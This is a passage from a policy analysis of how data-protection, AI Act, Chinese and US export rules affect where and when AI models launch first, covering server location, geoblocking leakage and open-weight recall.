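Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is the clearest example. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters is in Dublin, asked the company to delay training its models on posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta then paused the assistant's European launch. A month later it said it wouldn't release its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*.

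Meta AI finally reached 41 European countries in March 2025, in six languages and with only text features at first. The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts, but hadn't asked it to delay the assistant. Meta said in 2024 that without those posts it could offer only a second-rate product, but the version it launched in 2025 hadn't been trained on them. The regulator's request probably contributed to the delay, but Meta seems to have had more choice than its statements implied.

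The launch of Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, shows how much enforcement can matter. Google opened Bard to users in the US and the UK on 21 March 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until 13 July, 114 days later. In June, the Irish data protection regulator said Google hadn't yet given it a detailed briefing or a risk assessment. British data protection law was still nearly identical to the EU's, so the text of the law can't explain why Bard reached the UK first. Language may have played a part, since Bard started in English and Google added dozens of languages on the day of the EU launch, but that wouldn't explain the delay in Ireland, where most people speak English.

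GovAI also attributes the overall difference between the EU and the UK to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. Market size can't be the reason, because the EU is much larger and should have attracted earlier launches. But the difference is only about 15 releases, and these aren't independent tests, because one dispute between Meta and a regulator could delay a whole family of models.

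Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. One likely reason is that a face or voice can identify someone without a name and is harder to remove than a phone number. Meta's high rate also makes sense, since its social networks give it vast numbers of personal posts and photos to train on.

In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, names the GDPR as the main regulatory cause of the delays. He wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but GovAI measured only what Europeans lost by waiting, not what they gained in privacy, so its figures can't show whether the delays were worthwhile.

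### Has the AI Act delayed anything?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of GovAI's data. If developers had found these rules hard to meet, late releases should have become more common after August 2025, but none of the public releases in early 2026 were late.

This is weak evidence about the future, because the data ends about two months before the Commission could punish violations. A developer could have launched on time and postponed some of its paperwork. The GovAI researchers themselves warned that enforcement could create new barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

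Some developers seem to have launched before finishing the paperwork. The Act requires them to publish a summary of the material they used to train each model. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, listed 20 summaries as missing in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. A requirement can't have delayed a launch if the company launched without meeting it. A few large fines might lead developers to wait until every document is ready.

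### Late in Europe, but not displaced

All four developers in GovAI's study are American. They would probably launch in the US first, or everywhere at once, whatever rules Europe had.

A late European launch is therefore displacement only if Europe would otherwise have got the model at least as early as the US. This is plausible for many of the late releases, since GovAI found that 89% of all releases reached the EU without a delay. But the European delays probably didn't bring the US launches forward. Data protection law also isn't a safety check on frontier models, so even a clear case would be weak evidence of what a safety review would do.

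A European developer would be a better test. GovAI's study leaves out Mistral, a French company with its regulator and many of its customers in the EU. If Mistral started launching models in the US several weeks before it launched them in France, its nationality couldn't explain the order.

The study also includes only models released in the United States, so it would miss any model that a developer cancelled everywhere because of European rules. Peltzman thought American rules had caused some medicines to be cancelled in this way.

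### European launches since August 2026

GPT-6 Astra was an early test of whether the Commission's new powers would affect launch dates. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, a month after those powers took effect. It went first to business customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and reached all paying customers within days, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI had delayed the model for several weeks to rebuild its safety tools after the Hugging Face attack, but the delay affected every country.

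The EU had no pre-release check for OpenAI to avoid by launching elsewhere first. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after the launch, so some of OpenAI's customers were using the model before the agency could test it.

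A European hospital or bank that has to keep its data in the EU would still have had to wait for Astra, although it was officially available there. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that Microsoft's cloud service offered Astra in European regions, including France and Germany, but only in a form that let Microsoft process the data anywhere in the world. All six versions that kept data within a particular zone were American. A shortage of computing power may explain the delay, since OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its $200 plan that same week.

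Astra is only one model, and its developer had strong commercial reasons to sell it widely. Measuring the effect of enforcement would require a count like GovAI's that also covered releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI since August.

Europe has waited longer for products built on models. In mid-October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse agent and OpenAI's Dots agent had launched in the US but were still largely unavailable in the EU.

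| Launch | Type | First in the US | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Model | 3 September | Same month, without EU-only data processing |
| Muse | Agent | 8 September | UK in late November; largely unavailable in the EU in mid-October |
| Dots | Agent | September | Later extended to the EU, UK and Switzerland |
| Siri AI | Phone assistant | By mid-October | Apple withheld it from the EU |

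An agent raises legal questions that its underlying model may not. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) describes an assistant that can send emails, fill in forms, make purchases with the user's approval and remember details from earlier conversations. Such an assistant could mistakenly expose someone's messages or spend their money, so privacy and consumer law matter even if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

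Meta's AI assistant Muse reached the UK about 11 weeks after its American launch on 8 September (The News International, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse*). By the time it arrived, it had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). Britain doesn't require AI models to pass a check before release, but its data protection and competition regulators both spoke to Meta before the UK launch. *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme and changed the app's terms to make them fairer.

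These talks may have taken up some of the 11 weeks, but Meta also had other work to do. It signed agreements with British companies such as Sainsbury's and easyJet, and Reuters reported that employees had complained about faults, including a message with random bank balances. Meta said it had fixed the bug behind most of them. Even without regulators, the company might not have launched in the UK much sooner.

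OpenAI launched Dots in Europe after launching it in the United States, but RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) doesn't explain why. Some features still vary by country. For example, only American Plus subscribers can use ChatGPT Wallet to authorise purchases through the agent.

The dispute over Apple's Siri AI is a separate issue because it concerns competition. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Apple to let rival products work with the iPhone as well as its own do. Apple says this would give other companies' assistants access to private data, including almost all of a user's messages. It proposed to spend 18 months building a system to manage that access and asked for an exemption in the meantime.

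The Commission refused. Its spokesman said that the decision to withhold Siri AI "is Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault, the EU says*.

Apple and the Commission each have an interest in blaming the other. Apple wants the rule relaxed, and its customers' frustration puts pressure on the Commission. The Commission doesn't want Europeans to think its law has kept a product from them. But their accounts are compatible. The DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, though Apple would presumably have launched it in the EU if the law didn't require the company to open it to rivals. That requirement would apply even if the model behind Siri had passed every possible safety test. Apple also blames EU law for delaying features unrelated to frontier AI, such as controlling an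 iPhone from a Mac.

Even a market as large as Europe, which accounts for nearly 27% of Apple's sales, can get a product late. But counting Siri AI as a delayed model would make AI safety rules seem to delay releases much more than they have.

### Have Chinese developers launched abroad first?

A Chinese developer can launch a chatbot abroad while it waits for clearance at home, because China's filing rule covers only services offered to the public on the mainland. Chinese companies are therefore a better test of whether safety checks push launches abroad than American companies in Europe are.

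The best-known Chinese developers, including Baidu, mostly haven't done this with their main chatbots. Once officials have cleared a service, its developer can usually upgrade the underlying model without an obvious wait. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released R1 in its app, through its API and as downloadable weights on the same day, for users in China and abroad. The filing rule probably affects a company's first public service more than the new models that follow.

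A company's open weights can reach foreign developers before its chatbot is cleared for release at home. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-7B on 3 August 2023 but didn't open its Tongyi Qianwen chatbot to the Chinese public until 13 September, after receiving clearance. Foreign developers had an Alibaba model 41 days before ordinary Chinese users had the chatbot. However, Chinese developers could download the same weights from Alibaba's site, so the country of first deployment didn't change.

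MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, comes closer to being a case where safety checks moved a first launch abroad. It launched Glow, an app for chatting with invented characters, in China in 2022, but the app disappeared from Chinese app stores the next year. In June 2023 MiniMax launched a similar app, Talkie, abroad. It launched the Chinese counterpart, Xingye, in September, shortly after officials cleared MiniMax in the first group of companies. MiniMax had therefore launched at home before China introduced its generative AI rules and abroad first while the rules were being developed, as one would expect if the approval requirement had affected where it launched first. But foreign customers may also have been more willing to pay, and a companion app is very different from a frontier model.

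Another Chinese company, Butterfly Effect, began offering its Monica assistant abroad in 2023 but didn't complete the Chinese registration for a domestic version until March 2025. The foreign version relied partly on American models that their developers don't offer in China, so the company would have needed a different model for Chinese users even without China's filing rule.

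## Whose rules apply when a model is served from abroad?

A developer can serve its model over the internet from computers in almost any country, but this rarely avoids a release gate because few AI rules depend on where the computers are. Host-country gates generally depend on where the users are, and home-country gates on who the developer is. But remote serving lets a developer open a model to one country and not another without moving anything.

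### Four places

Suppose a developer in San Francisco runs its model in a Norwegian data centre, and a programmer in Paris uses it through a web app. The model writes faulty code for her, which exposes patients' records at a clinic in Madrid. The developer, the model, the user and the harm are in four different countries, whereas in a robotaxi accident the car, the passenger and the victim are all in the same place.

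American officials can prosecute the company and its managers, and Norwegian officials can inspect the data centre. French and Spanish officials can't easily do either, but they can act against the company's European offices or order app stores and internet providers to block the service.

If the developer moves the model from Norway to a country with no AI law, only one of the four places changes. The move frees the developer from a rule only if that rule applied because the model was running in Norway. Norway isn't an EU member, though it adopts much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area. Even under the AI Act, the test would be whether the company supplied the model to a market, not whether it ran the model there.

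The location of the computers matters under some laws. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Moving the servers to New Jersey would have removed one of those grounds for coverage, but a developer with customers in New York would still have been covered.

### The EU looks at supply

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Neither definition includes a condition about where the servers are.

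The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to remote serving. A developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model there through an API or a cloud service, or builds it into a chatbot that people there can use on the web. The programmer's web app therefore brings the San Francisco developer under the Act, and would still do so after the servers left Norway.

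The final guidelines specify the European market in every one of these examples, which the draft didn't do consistently, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). So if a developer opens its API to Americans in March and to Europeans in April, it places the model on the EU market in April, and the safety report under the Code of Practice is due then.

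A developer can also enter the EU market through someone else's product. Suppose a Canadian company buys access to the American model, builds a legal assistant on it and sells the assistant in France. The Commission would treat the model as on the EU market from the day the assistant goes on sale there, and would hold the American developer responsible for the model.

The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including any use of the model in products meant for Europe. The Canadian company would then become the model's provider and take on the duties. It would struggle to carry them out, since it would have to evaluate and document a model whose weights and training data it had probably never seen. Most such companies would presumably leave Europe out too. A developer that wants to launch elsewhere first needs to write the exclusion into its terms,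 because simply not advertising in Europe may not be enough.

In a few cases, the Act can apply because of where a model's effects occur. Internal use of a model can fall under the Act if it affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, an American employer that used its own unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris could be covered, even though nobody in Europe had access to the model. The Act's separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them, also cover foreign companies when people use a system's output in the EU.

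Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they place a model on the market. This gives officials someone to contact. A developer can keep the same representative for later models, so the requirement shouldn't delay each launch.

The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so the court has had little chance to rule. The court is unlikely to make the location of the servers decisive, because companies could then avoid the Act by renting computers abroad.

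Italy's data protection regulator has already rejected a similar argument. In January 2025 the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot, which stored its users' data in China, told the regulator that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The regulator still ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

### China looks at the public it protects

China's Interim Measures also apply to services that foreign companies offer to the mainland public. If the San Francisco developer opened its chatbot to people in Shanghai, it would need to comply whether the model ran in Norway, Virginia or Shanghai. The measures don't apply while it serves only people in Paris.

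Server location doesn't matter for Chinese companies either. A developer in Shanghai could serve customers in Paris from servers in Shanghai without completing the filing, as long as it kept the service closed to the mainland public.

Enforcement is different for services provided from abroad. If one breaks the rules, the measures direct the national internet regulator to have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it on Chinese networks. Officials can do this without finding the company or collecting a fine. A foreign developer that wanted to comply instead would also have to satisfy China's rules on foreign investment.

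### Is a chatbot's reply an American export?

American export law is harder to apply to remote serving because it was written for things that people send. A company may need a licence to ship controlled goods, software or technology abroad. It may also need one to release controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country, known as a deemed export. When a programmer in Paris types a question and gets an answer, the model stays on its server.

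For years the Commerce Department held that this kind of use wasn't an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), which runs export controls, concluded in an advisory opinion that renting out computing power over the internet was not itself covered by the export rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality.

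Weapons were an exception. A provider could still need a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. That rule depends on what the customer is doing, so moving the servers wouldn't avoid it.

The 2011 opinion is less relevant than its frequent citation suggests. It dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers, not with customers, as DeButts (2014) explains in a summary of all three opinions. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that the early opinions covered only a limited range of situations.

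The case most like an AI model served from abroad is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Foreign users sent data to a program on an American server and received the results without downloading the program. The bureau found no export of software, even when the users worked for foreign governments. But it added that there "may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when.

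Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 contradicted the general approach of these opinions. According to Mayer Brown, it treated API access to Fable and Mythos as a controlled "release". The letter cited the rule on foreign military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

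The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, so it would have applied to a French programmer whether she was in Paris or in San Francisco on a work visa. It was less clear whether it applied to an American in Paris. Sending the models abroad also required a licence, but it isn't obvious that answering a question from a user abroad counts as sending the model there.

Nationality is much harder for a developer to check than location. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for business customers, warns that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through a sales platform or coding tool that passes requests to it. Anthropic would see only a request from an American company. This helps explain why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

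### Three things the government could control

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possible targets of an export control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers when someone uses an API, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

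The outputs are a more plausible basis for blocking foreign customers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's reply might contain such information. If the model helped the programmer with a controlled hacking tool, its reply could be an export even though the model itself did not move. The 2014 opinion also leaves room for this reading. But this reading wouldn't cover the programmer's faulty code for the clinic, or most of what people ask a chatbot.

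To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop dangerous replies. Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagreed about this.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the further difficulty that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their outputs, as the controlled items. Under rules from 2016, potential access to a technology doesn't alone count as a release of it. Fable users never saw the model's weights, design or source code.

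The government's best reply is probably that a rival with enough access to a model can gain some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the first one's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay draws a close parallel with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

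Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument would have been much stronger for Fable, which was open to the public, than for Mythos.

The objections to treating all remote use as an export seem stronger, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It wanted the court to set the order aside, and NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that it planned to seek a preliminary ruling against enforcement.

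The government withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then voluntarily dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Another developer that received such a letter would therefore have the same arguments as Anthropic and no precedent to rely on. Even a good case might be decided too late to save a launch, since a model can fall behind the frontier before a court rules.

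### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025.

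The bill mainly targets a gap in the controls on chips. American rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can generally rent the same chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. The location of the computers makes a big difference here because the rules apply to the physical chips, and the rented chips never enter China.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the House bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use, over a network, of items under American jurisdiction. The bill doesn't list the items or countries, so the department would have to write rules before anything changed. Those rules could in principle cover AI models as well as chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud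 services too narrowly even for its original purpose.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department doesn't yet have this authority, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of the Senate version from Senator Dave McCormick's office, says only that the 2018 act doesn't "explicitly" address remote access.

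At the end of July 2026 the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote. Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. The current bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

### What moving the servers would achieve

The table applies each rule to the programmer in Paris. The American letter is no longer in force, but it shows how far a home country's pre-release check can extend.

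| Rule | What makes it apply | Servers in Norway | Servers in a country with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply to the EU market | Applies | Still applies |
| China's Interim Measures | Service to the public in mainland China | Doesn't apply | Still doesn't apply |
| California's SB 53 | Developer gives outsiders access | Applies | Probably still applies |
| US opinions of 2009 and 2014 | Transfer of software or technology | Ordinary use isn't an export; copying the weights there is a transfer | The same |
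| US letter of June 2026 | Sending the model abroad, or release to a foreigner | Licence needed | Licence still needed |

California's entry is less certain because its law defines deployment as giving a third party access, without specifying where the third party must be. Read literally, the law would require a Californian developer to publish its report even if the developer launched the model only in France. A court might read the law more narrowly, but the location of the servers probably wouldn't be the reason.

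Moving the servers could even strengthen the American government's position. To run the model in Norway, the developer has to copy the weights there, which is much more clearly an export than answering a question from a user in Paris. A developer that kept its servers in Virginia could at least argue that it had sent nothing abroad. No entry on the American control list now covers weights, because the Trump administration abandoned the Biden-era rule that would have created one, but the government can still require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter.

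Setting up a foreign subsidiary to run the model wouldn't help much either. The American parent would still have to transfer the weights to it. Under the EU guidelines, a company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name is the model's provider, so the subsidiary would take on the European duties.

The location of a developer's assets can affect enforcement. A company with no offices, staff or bank accounts in Europe might ignore a European fine, and the Commission would then have to rely on restricting access to the model. This could help a small foreign developer, but large American ones have European subsidiaries and a lot of European revenue to lose.

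American control covers American companies and technology but not foreign rivals. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU and Anthropic agreed in early June to let the EU's cybersecurity agency use Mythos 5, but the American order then cut off access. The article adds that Chinese models, which the order didn't cover, could reportedly do most of what Fable did. European customers who lost an American model could therefore turn to a Chinese one, whatever country it ran in.

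A developer can open one market before another without making any of these moves. The San Francisco developer could use the same computers in Norway to answer requests from New York on day 0 and refuse requests from Paris until day 30. A robotaxi company, by contrast, would have to build a second fleet. In the earlier calculation, launching elsewhere first was worthwhile when separating the markets was cheap, and remote serving removes most of the physical cost of doing so.

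The law is less clear about customers who work in both places. Suppose a bank buys access through its New York office on day 0, and its staff in Paris use the model through the bank's internal network. If the contract with the developer clearly excludes European use, the developer has a good argument that it hasn't yet entered the EU market. If the contract covers the bank's offices worldwide, the developer may have launched in Europe 30 days earlier than it intended.

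## How well can a model be kept out of one country?

A developer that releases a model in the United States a month before France has to keep French users out for that month. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can keep out most companies fairly well, but not determined individuals. If it publishes the weights, it can do little more than refuse to license the model in France.

### What a provider can check

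A provider can't see where its users are, so it relies on clues. The easiest to get is the network address, which gives a rough location for the connection. A paying customer's card shows the country of the bank that issued it. The provider can also ask people for a phone number or identity document, and ask companies who owns them. Any of these clues can make a user inside the country appear to be outside it, or the reverse.

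| Check | What it shows | Who may get in by mistake | Who may lose access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection seems to start | A Parisian whose traffic passes through another country | A New Yorker whose employer routes its traffic through Paris |
| Payment | Where the bank is | A customer of a foreign reseller | A recent immigrant still using a card from home |
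| Identity | Who registered the account | Someone sharing another person's account | A French citizen living in New York |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | A company that hides its real owner | A subsidiary whose staff all work in permitted countries |

The best check depends on what the rule covers. A French safety review would cover supply to people in France, so checking network addresses would fit it most closely. The American order of June 2026 was about nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in real time.

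Stricter user checks keep out more people in the country with the gate, but also turn away more legitimate customers elsewhere. In the earlier example, a model earned $30 million a day outside that country. If the checks wrongly turned away 1% of that business during a 30-day review, the developer would lose $9 million. At 10% it would lose $90 million, still far less than the $900 million it could gain by launching elsewhere first instead of delaying everywhere. A staggered launch is therefore worthwhile even if the block is imprecise. The developer also has little commercial reason to improve the block, because people who get through may be paying customers.

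### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had found a bug that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI blocked Italian network addresses on 31 March and restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

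The block lasted 28 days, about as long as the review in the example. It came with almost no warning, and neighbouring countries kept the service, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. But unlike a check before release, the block took away a service Italians had already been using for four months, and they may have tried harder to get it back than people would try to get a model they had never used. Programmers also kept access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology.

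The best-known result came out before the block ended. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences, so that a slow week everywhere wouldn't look like an effect of the block. On the first two working days of the block, the chance that a programmer in Italy published a new software release fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%.

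That result is much narrower than a 50% fall in output, because it applied only to releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly, and the drop in releases was gone after two working days.

The claim does not appear in the final version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). That version covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at the four working days before and after the block began. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italian programmers became about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported problem) on a given day.

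Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, although the estimate is imprecise. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty code. Models have become far better at programming since 2023, so a similar block today might be worse for beginners.

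A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Together, these studies don't establish how much output programmers lost, because the estimates vary with the group of programmers and the measure of output.

Leakage may also hide part of the loss. If a quarter of the affected programmers got around the block and lost nothing, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean an 11.6% fall for the rest. The true share is unknown, but many Italians at least looked for a way around. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for virtual private networks (VPNs) without the block. VPNs can make a connection appear to come from another country. Searches were 52.2 points above the estimate on the first working day and 20.6 points above it on average over the week. Google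 scales these figures to each country's own search activity, so the points are not percentages of all searches.

The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was also about 9.4% higher than expected that week. The number using its ordinary entry points barely changed.

None of these figures measures how many people reached ChatGPT. The extra searches faded within days, which could mean that people had found a way in or that they had given up. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour the first explanation, but they had no daily data on VPN use.

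### Share prices and office workers

Companies may have found the block harder to avoid. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares 228 listed Italian companies with 228 in the rest of the EU and the UK, matched by industry, size and profitability. Some were in industries where ChatGPT could do much of the work, such as information and professional services. During the ban, shares of the Italian companies in these industries did 8.7% worse than those of other Italian companies, after allowing for the same gap among the matched companies. Small and young companies also did about 7% worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly.

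The 8.7% fall is too large to be explained by the 28-day wait alone. A share price reflects many years of expected profits, so one month without a chatbot shouldn't remove almost a tenth of a company's value. The more exposed shares also showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have become less confident about how Italy would regulate AI in the long run. If so, most of the fall was a reaction to possible future rules.

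The peer-reviewed version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the share-price result. It found, using software that detects AI-written text, that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

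This is better evidence that a block can reduce use, because it measures use instead of interest in bypass tools. It also suggests that a block keeps out employees of large companies more than independent programmers. Bertomeu and colleagues note that employers, especially listed companies, may not allow VPNs on their networks, while many programmers who publish open-source code work for themselves or for small firms. A bank's lawyers will also usually make sure that it follows a provider's terms, even if its employees could easily get around the block at home.

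### Use from countries where the models aren't on offer

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China or Russia, so people there have had much longer than a month to find other ways to use it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), a University of Chicago study, estimated how often scientists in such countries used it anyway. The researchers trained a classifier on the abstracts of scientific papers before and after ChatGPT polished them, then applied it to papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023, about 12.6% of these papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries.

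The restricted countries still had the higher rate when the researchers compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. This comparison helps control for language, which could otherwise explain the higher rate because scientists who aren't native English speakers have more reason to want help with their prose.

The block didn't keep ChatGPT out of Chinese and Russian science, but even more scientists there might have used it without the block. Some may have had help from a foreign co-author who could use ChatGPT legitimately. Scientists have more colleagues abroad than most people do, so the result probably overstates access among the general public.

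In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic acknowledged that companies from China and other unsupported countries were still using its models, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. It therefore barred organisations controlled by such companies, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned by them, directly or indirectly. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

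A provider can't tell from a network address who owns a customer, so it has to investigate, and the answer isn't always obvious. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up in Berlin. The Chinese company's share of the start-up is only 36%, but it can control the start-up through the Singapore firm. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as ownership, so it would presumably exclude the start-up if Anthropic found out that the Chinese company controlled it.

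Five months later, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got past its checks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese developers of using these accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

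Much of this access came through commercial resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it.

Anthropic supports strict export controls and competes with the three companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. It wrote that it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers and senior staff, which would be strong evidence, but outsiders can't check it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

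Even if Anthropic is right about every account, the total isn't a leakage rate, because it leaves out accounts that Anthropic missed and people who used Claude for ordinary purposes. It also doesn't show how many attempts failed. A provider that improved its detection could report more fraudulent accounts while letting fewer people through.

When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is accurate, a well-organised company in a blocked country may wait only a day for a new model, while a law-abiding company nearby has to wait for the official launch.

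### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that runs a model itself can switch it off for everyone in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can keep copies, share them, or train them further to remove the safeguards. The developer can publish a fixed version, but it can't replace the old one on anyone else's computer.

Once a model's weights are publicly available for download in one country, they are in effect released worldwide. If an American developer publishes weights in the US while waiting for a French review, someone in Lyon can download them the same day, from the original site or from a copy. French officials could still order changes on day 30, but those changes would affect only people who chose to install the new version.

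After Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek's chatbot, people could still download the model's weights, including from Hugging Face, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) from the Brussels think tank CEPS. CEPS wants the EU to impose duties on Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites because most files pass through them.

A duty on the large sites not to offer a model would probably stop a lot of casual downloading, and businesses would notice if the model disappeared from those sites. But CEPS acknowledges that files also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks in many countries. The duty would work best before publication, when only the developer has the weights. After publication, it would mostly affect people who weren't trying hard to get them.

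Officials have some control over a model as large as Kimi K3, because most businesses would have to pay a hosting company to run it. A government can regulate a hosting company in its own country and can at least block a foreign one. It has neither option for a model that fits on a laptop.

### Licences that exclude countries

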